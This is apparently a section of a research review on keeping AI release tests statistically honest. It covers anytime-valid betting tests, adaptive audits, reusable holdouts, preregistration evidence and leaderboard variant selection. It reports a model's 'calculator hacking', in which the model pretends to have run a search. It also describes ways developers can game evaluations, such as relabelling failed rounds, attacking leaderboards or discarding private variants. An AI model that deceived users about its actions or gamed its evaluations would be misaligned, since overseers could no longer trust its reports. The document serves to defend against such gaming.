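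*The Online Closure Principle* (2022) calls this method alpha-spending, which is trial statisticians' name for dividing alpha among interim looks. The method works regardless of how the results of different rounds depend on one another, but *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) points out that it is generally conservative. *The Online Closure Principle* also gives a version that is never less powerful, but the gain comes after a successful test, which is when a release plan ends.

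The tests have to get larger as the number of rounds grows. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) proves that if they do not, the expected number of correct passes stays finite, even if the rounds never end and good candidates keep arriving at a steady rate.

A developer may know the formula and every item from past rounds without weakening the guarantee, as long as it does not know the items in the next round. However, it has a new reason to misreport the number of rounds. The first round is the easiest to pass, so a developer that has failed nine rounds would increase its allowance a hundredfold by presenting the tenth candidate as a new project. The holder therefore has to decide what counts as the same project. This can be unclear even to outsiders who follow the news, since Beaumont described OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay and Zeff called it a cancellation.

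### Tests that can stop at any time

Each round in the table still has a fixed number of prompts. Anytime-valid tests leave this number open too, so an analyst can check the results after every prompt and stop when the evidence is sufficient. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains these tests through betting.

A tester starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the coding agent is unsafe, meaning that it fails on at least 0.1% of prompts. After each prompt, the tester multiplies the money by the probability of the result for a good model, which fails on 0.01% of prompts, divided by its probability for a model at the tolerable rate of 0.1%. A success multiplies the money by 0.9999/0.999, a gain of 0.09%, and a failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, a loss of 90%. If the agent is unsafe, none of these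 bets makes money on average.

The money at a given moment is an e-value, a quantity that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The running series *E*₁, *E*₂, … is an e-process. Ville's inequality states that, if the hypothesis is true,

P(*E*_*t* ≥ 1/α for some *t*) ≤ α.

If the tester ever reached 100 units with more than 1% of unsafe models, a tester who always stopped there would finish with more than one unit on average, which is impossible in a game without favourable bets. The tester can therefore pass the model on reaching 100 units, or give up at any earlier point, and the false-pass probability is at most 1% however long the test runs.

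In an anytime-valid test, the agent passes after about 5,110 prompts if it never fails, and each failure adds about 2,560. A good model needs about 6,870 prompts on average and always passes eventually. The fixed test with one permitted failure needs 6,636 prompts but passes a good model only 86% of the time. However, nobody knows beforehand how long an anytime-valid test will be, so the holder needs enough unused prompts for a long one.

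If testing has to end while the tester has only 50 units, the tester can still use them by adding a final random draw, as described in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023). Here the draw would pass the agent with probability 50% and keep the total error at 1%, but a developer would find it hard to defend a release decided at random.

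Each bet has to be fair given everything that happened before, so the tester can't bet separately on prompts that resemble one another. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a study of how models read financial charts, therefore bets on independent blocks of items. For the coding agent, a block would be a template, and the tester would bet on the share of its prompts that fail. This takes about 5,110 templates without a failure, about four times the 1,260 in the illustrative plan. The plan needs fewer because it assumes a correlation of 0.1 within templates, while the betting method works without any assumption about that correlation.

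An anytime-valid test lets the tester look at one candidate's results any number of times, but it does not solve the problem of repeated candidates. The tester must start again with one unit after each change to the model. If the money carried over, reaching 100 units would show only that some candidate had been safe, much as a significant result in a LAGO trial shows only that some version of the treatment worked. The plan can combine the two methods by raising the target to 1/α_*k*, which is 33 units for the first candidate, 132 for the second and 296 for the third.

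Knowing the betting rule does not help a developer, but a developer that knows the upcoming prompts could train an unsafe model to handle them, and the bets would then favour the tester.

### An audit that chooses its own cases

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, used such bets to search for weak spots. Their auditor, a program, chooses each case based on earlier results. It bets against the claim that the system performs well enough on every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. At a 5% error level, it can declare a fault once it reaches 20 units.

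The researchers tried this on a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or substance use, from clinical notes. People had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% in individual categories. The researchers set the required level at 83%. The auditor started without information about which categories were weak, but it learned to draw most of its cases from them.

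A tester's money can grow quickly when a fault is this large. In a category with 58% agreement, a tester who bet on that rate would multiply the money by about 2.5 (0.42/0.17) at each error and by 0.7 at each correct answer, so four errors in a row would be enough to detect the fault. In a separate experiment with simulated faults in answers to science questions, an auditor given the weak group at the start needed 15 to 25 observations.

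Zhou and colleagues also test the opposite claim, that the auditor will find a fault within a budget of *m* observations. They prove that no anytime-valid test can reject this claim before the *m*-th observation with a probability higher than its error rate. The auditor may therefore report a fault at any time but must use up a budget fixed in advance before declaring a pass. This supports the rule of limiting passes and leaving the search for faults open.

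The coding agent can pass its betting test early because the prompts are a random sample and the claim is about its average failure rate. A search that picks difficult cases gives little information about the average, and if it finds no faults, the auditor may simply have been weak. In the experiment with science questions, auditors that followed a preset sampling scheme often passed systems with a simulated fault. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any fault that exists and has a large enough budget.

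### Limiting what each answer reveals

Fresh items for every round become expensive if the number of rounds has no limit. A holder can reuse items by telling the developer less about the results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The developer has its own training items, and the holder has a secret set of the same kind. For each question about an average, such as a candidate's failure rate, the holder takes these steps.

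1. Calculate the average on the training items and on the secret items.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, return the training average. The developer learns only that its own figure was about right.
3. If they differ by more, return the secret average with random noise added, and deduct one from a budget *B*.
4. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

The noise hides the influence of any single secret item, so the developer cannot use the answers to fit its model to particular items. With high probability, all answers to *m* questions are then within τ of the truth until the budget *B* runs out. The number of secret items needed grows with *B* and 1/τ², but only with the logarithm of *m*.

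In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Since a score can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, a team learns little from even a long series of submissions.

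A team can climb an ordinary leaderboard without any skill by submitting random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeping the submissions that score above 50%, and taking a majority vote among them. With 4,000 questions and 400 random submissions, the vote would score about 57% on the leaderboard and 50% on new questions. When Blum and Hardt ran this attack with 4,000 questions, it strongly distorted the ordinary scores but biased the Ladder's only slightly. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the ranking hardly changed, so honest teams would have lost little.

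For *k* submissions and *n* items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), while an attacker can push an ordinary leaderboard's error to the order of √(*k*/*n*). The table shows how many items the proofs require to keep errors within 10 percentage points over 100 submissions, with 95% confidence.

| Method | Scores covered by the guarantee | Sufficient number of items |
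|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, with all candidates fixed beforehand | Every score | 415 |
| Ladder, with a margin of 5 points | The best score so far | 40,000 |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of 5 | Every answer until the budget runs out | 6.9 million |

These proofs assume the worst possible developer, so smaller sets may work well in practice. But neither method suits rare failures. Measuring the coding agent's failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points, half the tolerable rate, would require hundreds of billions of items under either proof.

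Reusing test items raises the risk of a false pass much less when the developer sees only yes-or-no answers. Dwork and colleagues' second method, SparseValidate, limits the number of questions and the number of positive answers. If the developer could have seen any of *h* histories of answers, the probability of a false pass is at most *h* times what it would be on fresh items. For a plan that ends at the first pass, *h* is 1, so it can reuse items without a stricter threshold.

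Suppose instead that a developer tests 20 successive versions of its agent on the same secret items, and the holder stops answering after the third pass. Before the twentieth test, the 19 earlier answers include at most two passes, so there are 191 possible sequences of answers. To keep the false-pass probability in that test at 1%, the holder has to aim for 1%/191, or about 0.005%. With one permitted failure, this takes about 12,500 independent prompts instead of 6,640, and the holder can use the same prompts for all 20 tests.

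The drawback is that the developer never sees which prompts its model failed, so a developer that needs those prompts to fix the model may prefer to pay for new items.

These methods control only what the developer learns from the answers. They don't help if someone on the training team reads the secret prompts or if the model recognises the test. A developer could also get around the Ladder by submitting under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a developer submitted through ten subsidiaries, the test would need ten times as many items.

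## Whether registering a plan in advance reduces selective reporting

A limit on testing rounds does little if the developer can leave failed rounds out of its report. Registration is meant to expose these omissions by letting outsiders compare the report with the plan registered earlier. Most of the evidence on whether registration changes what researchers report comes from medicine and psychology. The evidence from AI is limited, and it concerns forecasts, benchmarks and leaderboards more than release decisions.

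### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 trials of drugs or dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, each costing more than $500,000 a year. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register, before publication, while all 25 later trials had.

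| Result for the main outcome | Before 2000, unregistered | From 2000, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Kaplan and Irvin think registration contributed to the drop, because investigators could no longer measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the main one. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If none of those 12 overlaps with the two successful trials, 14 of the 25 (56%) could have announced a benefit, almost the same share as before 2000.

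However, registration and date coincide exactly in this sample, so no analysis can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Registration also came late for many of the trials. Eighteen of the 25 had received their first funding before the register opened in 2000, and two published their results that same year, so their investigators almost certainly did not register a plan before the trial began.

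The trials also changed in what they measured, but this does not explain most of the drop in successes. Based on the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a bodily measurement, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, as their main outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can improve such a measurement without preventing a heart attack, so the change should have led to fewer successes. But successes also fell among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Of these, 7 of the 14 earlier trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

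Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether later trials compared new drugs with stronger alternatives, but the share using a placebo had hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). They mention that approvals of new cardiovascular drugs had declined since about 1998, so there may have been fewer good drugs to test. Better routine care could also have made a benefit harder to show by leaving less room for improvement.

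Success rates can be low, or fall, for reasons unrelated to registration. Only 33 of the 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* significantly favoured the new treatment on the main outcome. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* examines 35 fertility trials. The share without a significant result rose from 3 of 5 in 2010–2015 to 9 of 12 in 2021–2025, and trials with at least 700 participants became much more common over the same years. These counts are too small to establish a trend, but a before-and-after comparison can easily pick up a change in the trials themselves rather than an effect of registration.

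### Outcomes that change after registration

Registration does not stop investigators from reporting something other than what they planned. For the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. On average, investigators correctly reported 76% of a trial's planned primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones. They also added about five outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new.

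The project found problems in 58 trials and sent the journal a correction letter for each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Some journals published every letter they received, and others published none. Registration had made the changes visible, but only to people willing to compare long documents line by line. Most readers of the original articles never saw a correction.

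A discrepancy does not prove that the authors were hiding a disappointing result. They may have had a good reason for the change or run out of space, but readers can judge the reason only if the authors disclose the change. The evidence on adaptive trials is less direct. Few of them report an adjusted estimate, but we cannot infer from this whether their committees kept to the planned stopping rules.

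Some journals go further and publish registered reports, which means they review the plan before the researchers collect data and promise to publish the study whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

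This difference does not isolate the effect of the format, because researchers choose when to use it and may do so more often to test hypotheses they doubt or to repeat earlier studies. Still, support for 96% of hypotheses is implausibly high for honest tests of uncertain ideas. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would support only about 80% of them.

A dated plan lets others detect later changes to it. With a registered report, the journal decides whether to publish before the results are known, so it cannot reject the study for being negative, although the authors can still depart from their plan or withdraw the paper. For a model release, filing a hash of the plan is equivalent to a dated plan. Having an outside institute run each round of testing and publish every result would be closer to a registered report, because the developer could not withhold a failure.

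### OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4

A developer has already registered predictions about one of its own models. Williams and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations to predict how a newer model would behave. On 6 March 2026, they deposited forecasts for GPT-5.4, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. They also registered three hypotheses.

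1. The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each misbehaviour would remain as common as it was with the previous model.
2. They would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a benchmark of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This comparison covered the nine categories of prohibited content in the benchmark.
3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic.

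The plan set the measurement period at days 7 to 21 after release. To test the first two hypotheses, the researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures, then averaged the difference between the two methods over all nine categories. If the sign of each category's difference were random, there would be 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of signs. The P value is the share of these patterns in which the average favours the forecasts at least as strongly as the observed average does.

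After the release, the team made its simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The measurement period was over by then, but the researchers state that none of them looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates look worse than they were. The other was that they had miscopied the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which had favoured the simulation in the first comparison.

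| Version of the analysis | P for hypothesis 1 | P for hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts registered on 20 April, before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No version supported the first hypothesis. The final result for the second is barely significant, since its P value corresponds to 24 of the 512 patterns and 26 would have put it above 0.05. Because the corrections came after the team had seen the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory. Without the registered versions, the team could have reported only the 0.006, and readers would not have known that the March forecasts gave 0.13.

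The March registration protects against selective reporting better than the April one. The March forecasts preceded the conversations that would test them, so nobody could have fitted them to the outcomes. By the April registration, the outcomes already existed on OpenAI's servers. The registry shows the date of the forecasts, but readers have to trust the team that nobody had looked at the data. An outside holder of the usage data could have confirmed that nobody had.

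Registration also helps readers judge which results to emphasise. The paper's opening figure highlights how well the simulation did in categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 such categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer most needs warning of large changes, but it cannot know before release which categories will change that much, so it cannot trust the simulation only in those. The registered test covers all 20 categories, so it better shows whether the forecasts improve on the previous model's rates.

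The largest error was the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. If release had depended on this forecast, with an acceptance threshold of 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the model would have passed with a forecast rate of 1.7, even though its rate in use was 35.2, three and a half times the threshold. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that without those differences the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They reached this explanation after seeing the error, so forecasts for a later model would be a fairer test of it.

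The third hypothesis survived, since an audit of about 700,000 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. A behaviour at the threshold rate would have appeared in about 20 of them, and the registered plan assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is one behaviour, calculator hacking, which the team's audit would have caught before the release of GPT-5.1. Registering an assumption prevents researchers from changing it later but does not make it more likely to be true.

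None of the three hypotheses was a condition for releasing GPT-5.4. The study shows that a developer can register quantitative predictions and publish the ones that fail, but it provides no evidence of what a developer would do if a registered result would block a release.

### Registering a study of the next model

A trial investigator registers a plan before any patient has been treated, but a researcher who studies existing models can try a hundred prompts on a public model, find one that gives the desired result, and only then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that the researcher instead develop the procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

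The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model judged whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. The researchers took the true share of AI reviews to be zero, since the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the second, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. A dishonest researcher would want the first task to show a high share of AI reviews, or the second to show a high share of pairs in which the second day was lower.

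Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations that differed in prompt wording, examples and settings such as the randomness of the answers. They counted a configuration as producing a false result if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs. They ran all 11 on 14 existing models, registered the whole procedure on 25 March 2026, and then ran it on six models released later.

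| Task | False results with a later model to test | Did not recur on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

These figures combine old and new models. In the registered test itself, seven configurations had produced a false result on GPT-5.4, the last model before registration, and six of them failed to do so on Grok 4.20, the first model after it. GPT-5.4 was not among the models named in the registration, because it had come out only shortly before. This departure did not flatter the result. Starting from the previous model, GPT-5.3, none of the five false results would have recurred. (The researchers date GPT-5.4 to 5 March, a day before the registration that OpenAI's team describes as preceding the release. The difference does not affect the forecasts, because the measurement period started a week after release.)

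Comparing configurations chosen because they had already produced a false result with configurations in general shows how much the protocol achieves. In the food-diary task, a configuration that had produced a false result on one model did so on the next in 27% of cases, compared with 24% across all usable combinations of model and configuration in the published results. A researcher who searched for such a configuration before registering would therefore have gained almost nothing. In the peer-review task, the figures are 26% and 12%, so the search would still have roughly doubled the chance of a false result. For example, prompts that contained ten reviews at once produced false results on three models in a row.

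A false-result rate of about a quarter is still high, partly because the 53% cut-off is loose. A test at the 5% level would require 59%. Registering the procedure removes much of the advantage of searching, but the researcher still needs a sensible cut-off.

Thomas and colleagues argue that waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not prevent selective reporting, because four of the six later models still gave a false result with at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search would find it. A researcher could also register many plans in private and publish only the one that worked. Registries offer some protection, since AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. The protocol adds little delay. A researcher registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about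 ten days for the next eligible model.

The method does not carry over directly to release tests. It works because an independent researcher has no influence over the next model, whereas a developer builds that model and could train it to pass the registered test. The test items therefore have to stay out of the developer's reach, though the developer can be familiar with the model.

### Two registered benchmarks and their departures

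Two benchmark studies by Gringras departed from their registered plans. For one of them, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras published a table of nine departures, four of which later work had reversed. The other five included a different main statistical model, a sixth AI model, and a configuration error that cut the maximum answer length in the scaffolded tests from 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) to 1,024.

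The paper shows how much some of these choices mattered. The scaffold that splits up questions lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, or by 5.6 points without Claude Opus 4.6, which had also helped to build the test software. The drop was highly significant either way. The much smaller effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant without Opus. Gringras also reports which predictions failed. The results confirmed only one of four registered predictions about particular benchmarks: that a second agent acting as critic would reduce sycophancy.

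A second phase of the study departed further from its registration. The plan called for new questions, but all 600 had already appeared in the main study. Gringras did not run the registered statistical tests and presents the results as purely descriptive.

The departures are more serious in the second study, *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information that people need. Many of its 60 clinical scenarios come in pairs that present a similar case once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. Six models gave 3,600 responses in the main run. Claude Opus 4.6 scored responses for harmful omissions on a scale from 0 to 4, using a doctor's checklist.

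| Registered plan | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude pilot data | 540 of the 785 main scores came from a pilot; only 245 responses from the main run received such a score | Most of the evidence predates the planned study |
| Average the scores by scenario and exclude empty responses when testing each model for omissions | Analysed single responses and gave empty ones the worst score | All six models met the criterion for harmful omissions, compared with five under the registered analysis |
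| Test the gap between patients and doctors separately for each model | Added a test of all models together | The combined test gave P = 0.003; three of five models were significant separately |
| Revise the scoring instructions if doctors agreed too little with the scorer | Did not run this check | Nobody knows whether the main scores would have passed it |

The missing check matters most, because it could have forced a change in how responses were scored. Two doctors did grade 100 responses, but Gringras compared their grades with those of an AI judge other than Opus. Opus had scored only seven of the 100. Its average for those seven was 1.43, while the doctors' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that Opus might well have failed the check. The doctors also used a more lenient rubric than Opus, which could explain part of the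 gap.

Opus was also one of the five models tested. By its own scoring, it withheld more from patients than from doctors by 0.65 points, the largest gap of any model. The independent judge scored Opus's gap at 0.06 points. The general finding is more robust, since that judge also found an average gap of 0.22 points across the five models. The results did not support the registered prediction that models with more safety training would show larger gaps, but a test of only five models was unlikely to detect such a pattern.

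Registration did not prevent any of these departures, but it gave Gringras a fixed list to report against and readers a way to find those that weaken the conclusions. Two studies by one unusually open researcher cannot show how often others would disclose as much. A reader who saw only the summary of *IatroBench* would learn that most of its main scores came from a pilot, but not that the plan had ruled this out or that the check by doctors was missing.

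### Choosing the best of many private variants

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows how developers behave when they can make many attempts and publish only one. Its users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these comparisons from January to March 2025 and found that some companies were testing several unreleased variants at once. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over the three months. The companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

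Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. But a company that publishes the better score benefits from that luck. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the best would score about 21 points above its true level on average. With ten times as many votes for each copy, that advantage would shrink to about 7 points.

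The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differed in quality, and put the gain from choosing the best at about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation in scores the simulation assumes. In its own simulation of identical submissions, the differences were negligible even after 50 variants.

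In the simulation with identical variants, any gain from choosing among them is luck, and more votes remove it. In the one where the variants differ, the company may be choosing a model that voters prefer, in which case part of the gain will last. Choosing this way is reasonable when developing a product, but the published score doesn't show how many variants the company tried, and a rival that submitted only one had no such choice.

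In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it would state explicitly that every company may test several variants, and argued that the bias fades quickly as new votes arrive. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. This is a good remedy for luck, because votes cast after the company chose which model to release cannot have influenced that choice. It resembles the separate final trial in MOST.

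But new votes do not reveal the discarded scores. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for instance at three per company at a time. The operators' earlier reply stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the company's freedom to discard its other scores. The public could also have learned something from a list of all 27 scores about how reliably Meta could build good models, just as it can from a count of failed rounds for a release.

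A related incident in April 2025 led to a stricter rule. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry turned out to be a version customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the public version to the site. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models generally available to the public. The operators have also kept a public log of changes to their methods since July 2025. These steps make it harder to list one model and release another, but they do not limit the number of attempts.

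Private testing also gives a company data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the number of variants they tested from one to three, their share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on data that was 70% from the site. It won 49.9% of comparisons on a related benchmark, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without such data, but performance on other tasks improved little. A cap on variants would therefore limit how many attempts a company can choose from and how much it can adapt its models to the test.

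Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The leaderboard also measures what users like, and a company has more to gain from a high rank there than from a high score on a safety test. We therefore can't infer from this case how often developers choose among safety results, but it does show that large companies will make dozens of attempts when the rules allow it, and that outsiders may have to collect their own data to detect them.

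### The missing study of release rounds

No published study appears to have tested whether a registered limit on release rounds reduces false passes or selective reporting. OpenAI's forecasts did not limit rounds, and the cap of three leaderboard variants has only been proposed.

A direct test of registered limits would be slow. Suppose that 20% of released models have a serious fault that the tests should have caught, and that a registered limit would halve this share. By the formula for comparing two recovery rates, a study with 80% power would need about 196 releases with a limit and 196 without. The four companies in the study by Thomas and colleagues released 20 eligible models in less than ten months. At that pace, 392 releases would take almost 16 years. Releases from one company also resemble one another, so the study would need more than 392. Comparing the years before and after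 a new rule would be quicker, but it would have the same weakness as the comparison of heart trials, because models, tests and staff would also have changed.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by giving many teams the same small model with a deliberately hidden fault. Half the teams could retest it as often as they liked, while the others would have a limit on retests registered in advance. The researchers would then count how many teams in each group released the model with the fault intact, and how many repaired it but could not release it because of the limit.

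Researchers could more easily study whether registration makes reporting more complete. If developers registered their planned number of rounds with an outside body that logged each round as it took place, auditors could compare the log with the system card, as COMPare did with trial outcomes. Even a few dozen releases would show whether developers leave out failed rounds often or only occasionally.
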